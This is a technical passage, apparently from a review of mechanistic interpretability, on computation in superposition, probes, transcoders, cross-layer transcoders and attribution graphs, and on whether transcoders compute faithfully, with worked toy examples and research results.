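| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | In superposition | At most two | Exact | √m′·log m′ |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | Either | Two | Correct on more than half of the relevant inputs | √(m′·log m′) |

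*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a vector needs so that threshold units can read the AND of every pair of features stored in it. Even for this one task, the answer ranges from 2k·log m to 16k·log m depending on what counts as success, when k of m features are on and k is much smaller than m. These are numbers of dimensions, not neurons, because each AND has its own unit.

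The highest figure applies if the threshold is halfway between the scores for one and two active features and the expected number of errors has to approach zero. If only the chance of making any error has to approach zero, half as many dimensions are enough. The requirements differ because an inactive feature that happens to overlap strongly with the stored vector can make its ANDs with many active features wrong at once. Such cases are rare, but each one adds many errors to the expected number. Choosing the best threshold cuts both figures by a factor of four.

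### What training finds on the universal AND task

All of these constructions were designed by hand, and training might not find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on universal AND. A typical network had 100 input features, three of them on at a time, and used 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs. The networks learned the task, but differently from Hänni and colleagues' design. Every neuron read every feature with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest.

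For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on which weights are positive. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features on, the neurons in each group have these activations:

| f₁ | f₂ | A: both weights positive | B: only f₁'s positive | C: only f₂'s positive | D: both negative | 4·(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
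| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every neuron contributes to every AND in this solution. Each neuron picks up more interference than in the sparse design, but the readout averages over far more neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error falls as 1/d with d neurons, compared with roughly 1/√d for the sparse design. The dense solution is therefore better when few features are on. When ten or more features were on, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as scoring each pair by 0.4·(f₁ + f₂) instead of computing an AND.

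Methods that look for a small set of neurons behind each feature have a problem with such a layer, because no small set exists. However, Newgas gave the network a separate, freely trained readout for every AND, and a language model has too many pairs of features to have a readout for each.

### The compressed-computation dispute

A better-known test uses a simpler function than AND. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was usually zero and otherwise lay between −1 and 1. If each neuron computed only one function, the network could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error and appeared to compute all 100 functions about equally well.

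Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to another part of the model. Braun and colleagues had stored the inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with a residual connection that carried them past the neurons to the output. The directions overlapped slightly, so reading one input back from the stream also picked up a little of the others. To get the right total, the neurons had to produce

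ReLU(x) + M·x

where the matrix M contains the corrections for these overlaps. The second term is linear, so the network could reduce its error by approximating that term, without computing any more ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained an equivalent network in which they could set M directly. With M = 0, the network no longer did better than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued without it, the advantage disappeared immediately. Larger values in M gave a bigger advantage, up to a point. They could not fully explain the trained network. A solution they built from M alone showed the same general pattern but did not reach the same low error. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs.

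In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was just ReLU(x), and changed the loss. (Heimersheim worked on all three studies.) With squared error, the network still learned half of the functions and ignored the others, but with the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. For example, if half of the outputs are wrong by 1 and the rest are exact, the average is 0.5 for both losses. If every output is wrong by 0.8 instead, the average squared error rises to 0.64, but the average fourth power falls to 0.41. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution.

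The network gives each input a code, which is a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the input is positive. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. Input weights are about 0.34 for neurons in the code and slightly negative for the others. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so each output depends mostly on the neurons in its own code. Because the codes overlap, each active input leaks into other outputs. The network reduces this leakage by shrinking all its outputs to about 0.81 times the correct value.

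Two tests support this description. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's code, using pairs with codes of equal size. The largest output was always the second input's. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a code, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for computing only half of the functions. Codes they designed themselves, with five neurons per input and little overlap, did equally well.

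This is the clearest evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the codes resemble the sparse random connections of Hänni and colleagues. But each output depends on only one input, so the network never has to combine two features. The solution also depends on the loss, and language models are trained with neither of the two losses compared here.

Other toy networks also share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe one that computes absolute values this way. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports sparse binary codes in a network that must output the few active tokens from a large vocabulary. As with the ReLU network, the codes explain most of what the network does, but not all of its weights.

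### Reading the codes from the weights

Networks trained on ANDs sometimes learn something close to output channels. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) calls this feature channel coding. The inputs to one AND have the same pattern of weights across a set of neurons, and the sets for different ANDs overlap. The neurons in the overlaps are therefore polysemantic and look confusing if you examine them one at a time.

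Adler and colleagues find the codes from the signs of the weights alone. If two inputs both have positive weights into the same group of neurons, and the output for their AND uses that group, those neurons form a channel. In a trained network with 16 neurons, some neurons provide evidence for a particular AND when they fire, while others provide evidence against it. The more channels share the same neurons, the more they interfere, which limits how many features the network can compute accurately. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later version of the work, uses this limit to relate the number of parameters to the number of features a network can compute.

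The method has an advantage over training a dictionary such as an SAE because it directly describes how the weights connect inputs to outputs. But it requires knowing what each input and output means, and researchers don't know this for the dimensions of a language model's residual stream. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their tests with four variables do not really reach superposition. The tests therefore support the claim that training can find shared codes more strongly than the claim that these codes let a network compute more features than it has neurons.

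*computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a toy version of the name-recognition task from the earlier athletes example, in which a hand-built network recognises valid pairs of first names and surnames in superposition. A network trained on the same task only partly used the hand-built mechanism.

### Readable features that nothing uses

Even random, untrained layers make ANDs readable. To read one, Hänni and colleagues add the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtract those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, there is no bias, and only these two features are on, the same-sign neurons average about 0.80, because their two weights reinforce each other, and the opposite-sign neurons average about 0.33. With only one feature on, both groups average about 0.40.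 The difference between the groups is therefore 0.47 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, and multiplying it by about 2.1 gives the AND. Other active features add noise, but a wider layer averages it out.

Newgas confirmed this on the universal AND task by freezing the first layer at random weights and training only the readouts. The readouts had a similar pattern to those of the fully trained network. Training the first layer reduced the error, but the layer already computed the ANDs with random weights.

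This makes probes hard to interpret. Probes are linear readouts that researchers train on labelled examples to find a property in a model's activations. In 2024, Marks observed that probes could find the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. It would be surprising if a model had learned a separate feature for each XOR, but it doesn't need to, because a probe can read the XOR wherever it can read the two features and their AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that many of these XORs are side effects of the layer's nonlinearity and play no role in later computation.

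Unused XORs could still mislead a probe. If f₂ is off in every training example, f₁ and the XOR have the same value in each. A probe trained to find f₁ might learn the XOR instead, and would then give the wrong answer whenever f₂ is on. Newgas suggests that this doesn't always happen because, in the dense solution, reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading f₁, and the usual training methods for probes favour small weights.

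A useful check is to run the same probe on a layer with random or shuffled weights, much as Google DeepMind's team compared trained and shuffled layers on athletes' names. If the probe does better on the trained layer, that is evidence that training strengthened the combination, but a later layer may still not use it. The same uncertainty applies to SAE features. Hänni and colleagues warn that a direction can explain much of the variance in a layer's activations without the model using it.

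## Transcoders: replacing an MLP layer with a sparse, wider one

A layer can make a combination of features readable even if nothing uses it, so researchers need to trace which input features produce which output features, and which later features depend on those outputs. Transcoders are meant to make this possible. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer and has many more hidden units than the original, but only a few of them are active on each token.

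### Why SAEs don't connect features across a layer

Suppose you train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output. The first SAE represents some feature by a direction d with activation z, and the second reads another feature with an encoder vector e. A common estimate of how much the first feature contributes to the second is

z·(eᵀ·J·d)

where J is the layer's Jacobian, which changes from one input to the next. Ablation has the same limitation, since removing one input of the AND neuron matters only when the other is on.

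*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature, present before the MLP layer, helps activate another feature after it. The experiment wouldn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames sometimes have no effect. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer, but doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one text.

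### How a transcoder works

A transcoder receives the same input x as the MLP layer and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector, which is a column of W_dec. They correspond to a neuron's read and write vectors, so a transcoder is itself a plain MLP layer and can compute a new feature in the same way. Training makes its activations sparse by minimising

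‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·Σ_i z_i

This loss has the same form as an SAE's, except that the target is the MLP layer's output instead of its input. The factor λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to error.

To see the trade-off, suppose the layer's output has length t, and one feature, with activation z, has a decoder vector of length one in that direction. The loss is then (t − z)² + λ·z, which is lowest at z = t − λ/2, or at z = 0 if t is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the transcoder reproduces an output of length 2 with length 1.9, and omits any output shorter than 0.1.

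The penalty also favours features for common combinations. If "red" and "square" each contribute a vector of length one, and the two vectors are perpendicular, separate features have a total activation of 2. A single "red square" feature can produce the same sum with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. A transcoder may therefore learn a conjunction that the original layer never computed, which is one reason to doubt that it works the same way as the layer.

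### Connections between features

Now suppose transcoders replace the MLP layers at two depths. The earlier one adds Σ_i z_i·dec_i to the residual stream, where dec_i is the decoder vector of feature i. A later feature j reads the stream with its encoder vector enc_j. Ignoring layer normalization, feature i therefore contributes

z_i·(dec_i·enc_j)

to the input of feature j at the same token. The dot product is fixed once training ends, and only z_i depends on the text. With SAEs, the Jacobian stands between the two features and mixes these parts together.

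The fixed part can show what a feature computes. If two earlier features take values of 0 or 1, and each has a connection of 1 to a later feature with a bias of −1, the later feature is an AND gate. The nonlinearity is now in one feature's threshold instead of being spread over thousands of neurons.

If an attention head carries feature i to another position, the contribution becomes z_i·α·(enc_j·W_OV·dec_i). W_OV is the fixed linear map the head applies to the vectors it moves, and α is the attention weight, which depends on the text.

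Researchers can also compare a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from this list alone that the feature probably responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

### Interference weights

A fixed connection between two features can be large but have no effect on real text if the features are never active together. Such connections arise under superposition because some pairs of decoder and encoder vectors overlap a lot by chance. Researchers call them interference weights.

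Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in an 18-layer research model, where many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games came from features with no clear relation to games. They sampled 1,000 features and checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The test is less informative for negative weights, because a strong negative connection may be what prevents two features from being active together.

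One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. This made many more of the game feature's top connections understandable. However, the ranking then depended heavily on which features occur together, so some extremely small weights rose to the top, and it still handled inhibition poorly. Another remedy is to consider only the features active on one task. For two-digit addition, most of the remaining connections made sense.

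Interference weights also occur outside transcoders. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread found them between the original parts of a tiny language model. When they removed individual weights and measured the change in prediction error, they found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so keeping only the largest weights would retain some harmful ones and lose some helpful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying connections on one prompt at a time.

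### Early tests against SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced an MLP layer's output with a transcoder's prediction or an SAE's reconstruction, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. For a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs, even though the SAEs received the original layer's output and only had to reproduce it. However, the learning rate for both came from tests on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

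They also inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's input, without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, too small a difference to favour either method. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

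Dunefsky and colleagues also ran blind case studies, in which they chose random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what activated them without reading the texts that did so. For one feature, they found contributions from features for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket a few tokens earlier. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. They then checked the texts and confirmed this, finding examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

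An MLP layer can compute this kind of combination after attention has brought the year, surname and bracket to the semicolon's position. The test was not completely blind, however. First-layer features often stand for single tokens, so a list of the active ones reveals much of the text. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore barred themselves from using that list in most of the case studies.

### Skip transcoders

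Near any given input, a transcoder with 32 active features is a linear map that responds to changes in at most 32 input directions. The original layer can respond to many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path to make up for this:

TC(x) = W_dec·TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc) + W_skip·x + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no sparsity penalty. A linear path can reproduce the linear part of what the layer does, which leaves the sparse features to represent what the nonlinearity adds. The linear path cannot create new features itself.

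To measure interpretability, Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to judge which other texts would activate it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table also shows how much prediction loss rose when each substitute's output replaced an MLP layer's. The SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. A dash means there was no plain transcoder for comparison.

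| Model | Active features | Correct judgements: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
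| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every model. Plain transcoders were easier to interpret than SAEs but damaged predictions more, unlike in the earlier study. Oddly, the damage was greater with 64 active features than with 32, so differences between training runs may account for some of it. No features describe what passes through the skip path, so that part of the layer's computation is left unexplained. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip to future work.

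These tests can't show whether a method finds the layer's real components, because nobody knows what those components are in an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which the components are known, because each MLP output is by design a sum of a few value vectors. In this model, a transcoder had 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and its closest matches was 52.6% higher. But the model was built with the sparse structure that transcoders assume. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that in ordinary models, over half of the transcoder activations in late layers come from features that match a single neuron.

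### Cross-layer transcoders

Separate transcoders for each layer often repeat the same feature. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps of only Copenhagen features. They think the model may have to keep strengthening a feature because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, which makes older information relatively weaker.

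A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with one feature. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k·x_k)

ŷ_m = D_{1→m}·a_1 + D_{2→m}·a_2 + … + D_{m→m}·a_m

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, and ŷ_m is the predicted MLP output at layer m. JumpReLU leaves an input unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations. The fixed connection from one feature to a feature in a later layer is the dot product of two vectors: the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for all layers before the later feature's layer, and the later feature's encoder vector.

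In the Copenhagen example, the CLT used only first-layer features for the whole chain. This makes the explanation simpler but can hide something the model does. The per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the CLT left out.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. With L layers, a CLT needs L encoder matrices and L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For 32 layers, that is 560 matrices, compared with 64 for separate transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 processor. However, they find that CLTs need fewer features in total, so CLTs perform at least as well as separate transcoders trained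 with the same amount of compute.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released skip transcoders for all layers of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The collection's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. Smaller CLTs now take fairly little compute to train. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, trained one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Its CLTs for that model and GPT-2 explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

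### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

The strictest test of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is to replace all the MLP layers with it and run the model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded easy cases. Errors also accumulate, since each layer receives the imperfect outputs of the ones before it. Barez and colleagues caution that the result comes from a small model and short texts, so it may not hold more widely.

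To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and layer normalization scale factors. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the original MLP output and the prediction of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The local replacement model then gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the CLT is accurate.

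With everything else frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds. Each feature's input is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, plus any constant bias. An attribution graph shows these contributions as weighted arrows leading to the model's possible next tokens. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues usually keep only the most influential tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

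The error terms represent whatever the CLT missed, and the graph does not show what produced them. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

Freezing attention also hides some computation. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention selected this word because it followed "Aunt". Any other combination the model computes through its attention weights will also be missing from the graph.

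The graph also omits inactive features. If a feature computes "f₁ but not f₂" and f₂ keeps it off, the feature does not appear, even if the answer depends on it being off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are missing from the graph when a familiar name suppresses them.

### How a graph shows features combining

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital" lead to features that promote an initial D, and features for "Analytics" lead to one that promotes an A in the next position. Both paths feed a group of features that promote "DA", a combination that neither word provides alone. This group then helps activate features for the whole answer.

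The arrows don't fully determine which logical function a feature computes, because the function also depends on the feature's threshold. Suppose the D path contributes 3 to a "DA" feature and the A path contributes 2. With a threshold of 4, the feature activates only when both paths are active, as in an AND. With a threshold of 1, either path is enough, as in an OR.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing groups of features, as they did for addition, with attention still frozen. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "DA" features, as expected. Reversing the "DA" features had only a minor effect on the answer. The test is therefore better evidence that the "Digital" and "Analytics" features drive the "DA" features than that the "DA" features are important for the output.

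Such tests are also less demanding than they look, because with attention frozen, changing one feature almost necessarily has the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly. Only effects further along the path are informative. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts, in which they ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72.

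Individual features are often narrower than their labels. Three features responded to "Digital" in the acronym, and Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand because they had the same role. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The graph for Michael Jordan's sport has a first-layer feature for his full name, the conjunction Google DeepMind's team had looked for. But it also has features for "Michael" and for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan.

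*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used graphs from per-layer transcoders to study a word choice that depends on a later word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed features that promote "a" or "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely on prompts that needed "an". Making them five times stronger greatly increased the probability of "an" in cases where a model had wrongly predicted "a".

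They then repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker. This is good evidence that the intermediate features matter, because the effects could have stayed strong if "accountant" had a direction similar to that of "an".

### Three descriptions of "greater than"

GPT-2 small should continue the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced much of this ability to neurons in MLP layer 10, counting from zero. Each important neuron raises the scores of some years and lowers others, depending on the starting year, and their combined effect raises later years relative to earlier ones.

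Dunefsky and colleagues used a transcoder on the same layer. Its features fire for starting years in certain ranges and promote the years that follow. The fixed connections through attention head 1 in layer 9 also pointed to two-digit numbers as the source, even though these make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

To compare features with neurons, they kept only the units of each kind whose activations varied most across 100 prompts and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features preserved more of the ability than the neurons did. Performance fell sharply when they added the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally. Without that feature, a handful of features still preserved as much of the ability as many more neurons did, but even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

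Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features, which matched the original model's predictions on 59% of tokens with 79 active features. When the model predicted the end year of a war that began in 1711, some influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one of these promoted 62 even after 90. Another influential feature worked only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Other features promoted even numbers after odd ones or multiples of five, and one promoted small numbers, which is often wrong for this task.

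Goodfire notes that the narrowest features look more like special cases in a lookup table than the neurons do. This is partly because all the features came from the graph for 1711, whereas the earlier studies chose units using many starting years. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect separately, so a feature that ignores the starting year could still be part of a group that responds to it. A feature for the year 11 alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 stores a separate rule for that year, especially since the neurons and the single-layer transcoder both support a more general description of the same behaviour.

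## Whether transcoders compute the way the original layer does

The feature for the year 11 may be part of how GPT-2 compares years, or it may exist only in the transcoder. Accurate predictions can't show which is true, because two systems can reach the same output by different steps, as different sorting programs do. This matters more for a transcoder than for an SAE, because a transcoder is supposed to show how a layer computes, while an SAE only describes what a vector contains. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that a transcoder can have easily interpreted features and a small error but still use the wrong mechanism, and may then behave differently from the layer on unusual inputs.

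Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely a substitute's computation matches the original's. They measure it by making the same change inside the original model and the substitute and comparing the responses. Many other tests compare only outputs. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers of an image generator with transcoders. The new images keep the composition and style of the originals but lose fine detail. This is good evidence that the transcoders predict the layers' outputs well, but it provides little evidence about how they compute them.

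Transcoders have less freedom than sorting programs because each one has to predict its own layer's output from that layer's real input, with a single nonlinear step. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same partly sorted list after every step would probably be the same program. Transcoders no longer have to match their layer's output when training rewards only the model's final output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains some transcoders this way and tests them under three conditions: replacing one layer at a time, replacing every layer while giving each transcoder the original model's residual stream, and replacing every layer while giving each transcoder a residual stream that contains the errors of earlier ones. A perfectly faithful substitute would do about equally well in all three.

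### A feature that memorises one input

Olah's toy model is a layer that computes absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most of the inputs are zero at any one time, and the others lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer finds almost exactly the original neurons. Olah then repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature that fires on p and writes p:

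p·ReLU(λ·(p·x) − b)

The original layer has no such neuron and treats p like any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three inputs also changed so that they no longer fired on p.

In a simplified example of what can go wrong, the new feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes to all three outputs. The feature for x₁ has become ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the features for x₂ and x₃ have changed similarly.

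| First three inputs | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If inputs like the last one are rare in the training data, this mistake adds very little to the training loss. In return, p now activates one feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. A single "red square" feature can be favoured over separate ones for "red" and "square" for the same reason. The total benefit depends on how often p occurs and how heavily training penalises active features. When Olah varied both, their product determined whether the memorising feature appeared.

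Web text contains many repeated passages, so transcoders for language models have many opportunities to memorise. But language models memorise repeated passages too, and a faithful transcoder should have features for those passages. The existence of such a feature therefore doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder memorised the passage.

### Matching Jacobians

In the simplified example, the two mechanisms respond differently to small changes near p. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer raises only the first output, while the transcoder raises all three because a single feature produces them. For these inputs and outputs, the original layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere.

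Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 in the example. A Jacobian is a better target than the weights because many different sets of weights can produce the same layer. For instance, doubling a ReLU neuron's read vector and bias and halving its write vector doesn't change what the layer does. The Jacobian stays the same, and it also reflects which neurons are active together.

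With a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, each Jacobian would have almost 17 million entries. To avoid computing them all, Olah multiplies the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP·v − J_TC·v‖². On average, this is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, it removed the memorising feature, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

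A transcoder could match the derivatives spuriously, using features that barely fire. For example, a feature with a read weight of 100 and a bias of −99.99 has an activation of only 0.01 at an input of 1, so a penalty on total activation hardly affects it. But its derivative is 100, so it can change the Jacobian a lot while adding almost nothing to the output. Olah suggests a penalty closer to a count of active features would help. Another option is to penalise the product of the lengths of each active feature's encoder and decoder vectors.

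Olah also argues that the match shouldn't be perfect if the layer uses superposition. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features. The layer might then respond strongly to changes in one direction, because of the active feature, and weakly in nine others, because of the features that share its neurons. A transcoder that matched all ten responses would copy this interference as well as the computation. But a weak response could also be a small part of the computation, so it's unclear how close a match to aim for. Olah describes the results as preliminary, and they don't show whether the method works on a language model.

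### The limit on rank

A transcoder usually can't match the whole Jacobian anyway. Its own Jacobian is

J_TC = Σ dec_i·enc_iᵀ

where the sum covers only the active features. The rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent directions it responds to, can't be higher than the number of active features, often fewer than 100. In a plain ReLU layer, each active neuron adds one such term, which means roughly 400 to 2,000 terms on a typical input in the model that Geva and colleagues studied. The rank of the real Jacobian can therefore be in the hundreds or more, up to the dimension of the residual stream.

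How much this matters depends on how evenly the layer responds to different directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the highest cosine similarity that any matrix of rank k can have with the real Jacobian:

√((σ₁² + … + σ_k²)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …))

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how strongly the layer responds in each independent direction, from strongest to weakest. If a layer responded equally to 1,000 directions, a transcoder with 50 active features could reach a similarity of at most 0.22. If the layer responded ten times as strongly to 50 of those directions as to the others, the limit would be 0.92.

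The rank limit is not the only problem. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of only about 0.3, nearly all of it from transcoder features that resemble single neurons. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the layer's own neurons gave a closer match, even though the same rank limit applies to them. Better prediction also doesn't necessarily bring a more faithful mechanism. Larger transcoders generally predict a layer's output more accurately, but in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that they tended to match the layer's computation less closely. The paper's alternative, whose units can each respond to many directions, matched better.

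A skip transcoder's linear path can raise the Jacobian's rank, but it adds the same matrix to it for every input, while the real layer's response varies with the input.

### How cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom to diverge, because its features also write to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what this can do in a network whose circuit they built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs that are each 1 or −1. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

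e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 when a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 when c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each value has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition does not complicate the result.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with about two active features per input. Only eight features were ever active, all in the first layer. Four of these detected the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output, so the CLT had replaced a two-step circuit with a one-step lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer also gave perfect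 outputs, but they kept both steps, and the second layer's features read only e, f, g and h.

Intervening on e shows the difference. Suppose a and b differ and c and d differ, so that e and g are both 1 and the answer is 1. If you set e to zero in the original network, the second layer computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The CLT would still predict 1, because its features read only a, b, c and d. Yet this CLT would pass the three-condition test described earlier, since it makes no errors that later layers could receive.

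The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. For each CLT feature, it increases with the feature's activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length one to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N and N. Some CLTs fix the number of active features instead of using a penalty, and in these a feature counts once no matter how many layers it writes to.

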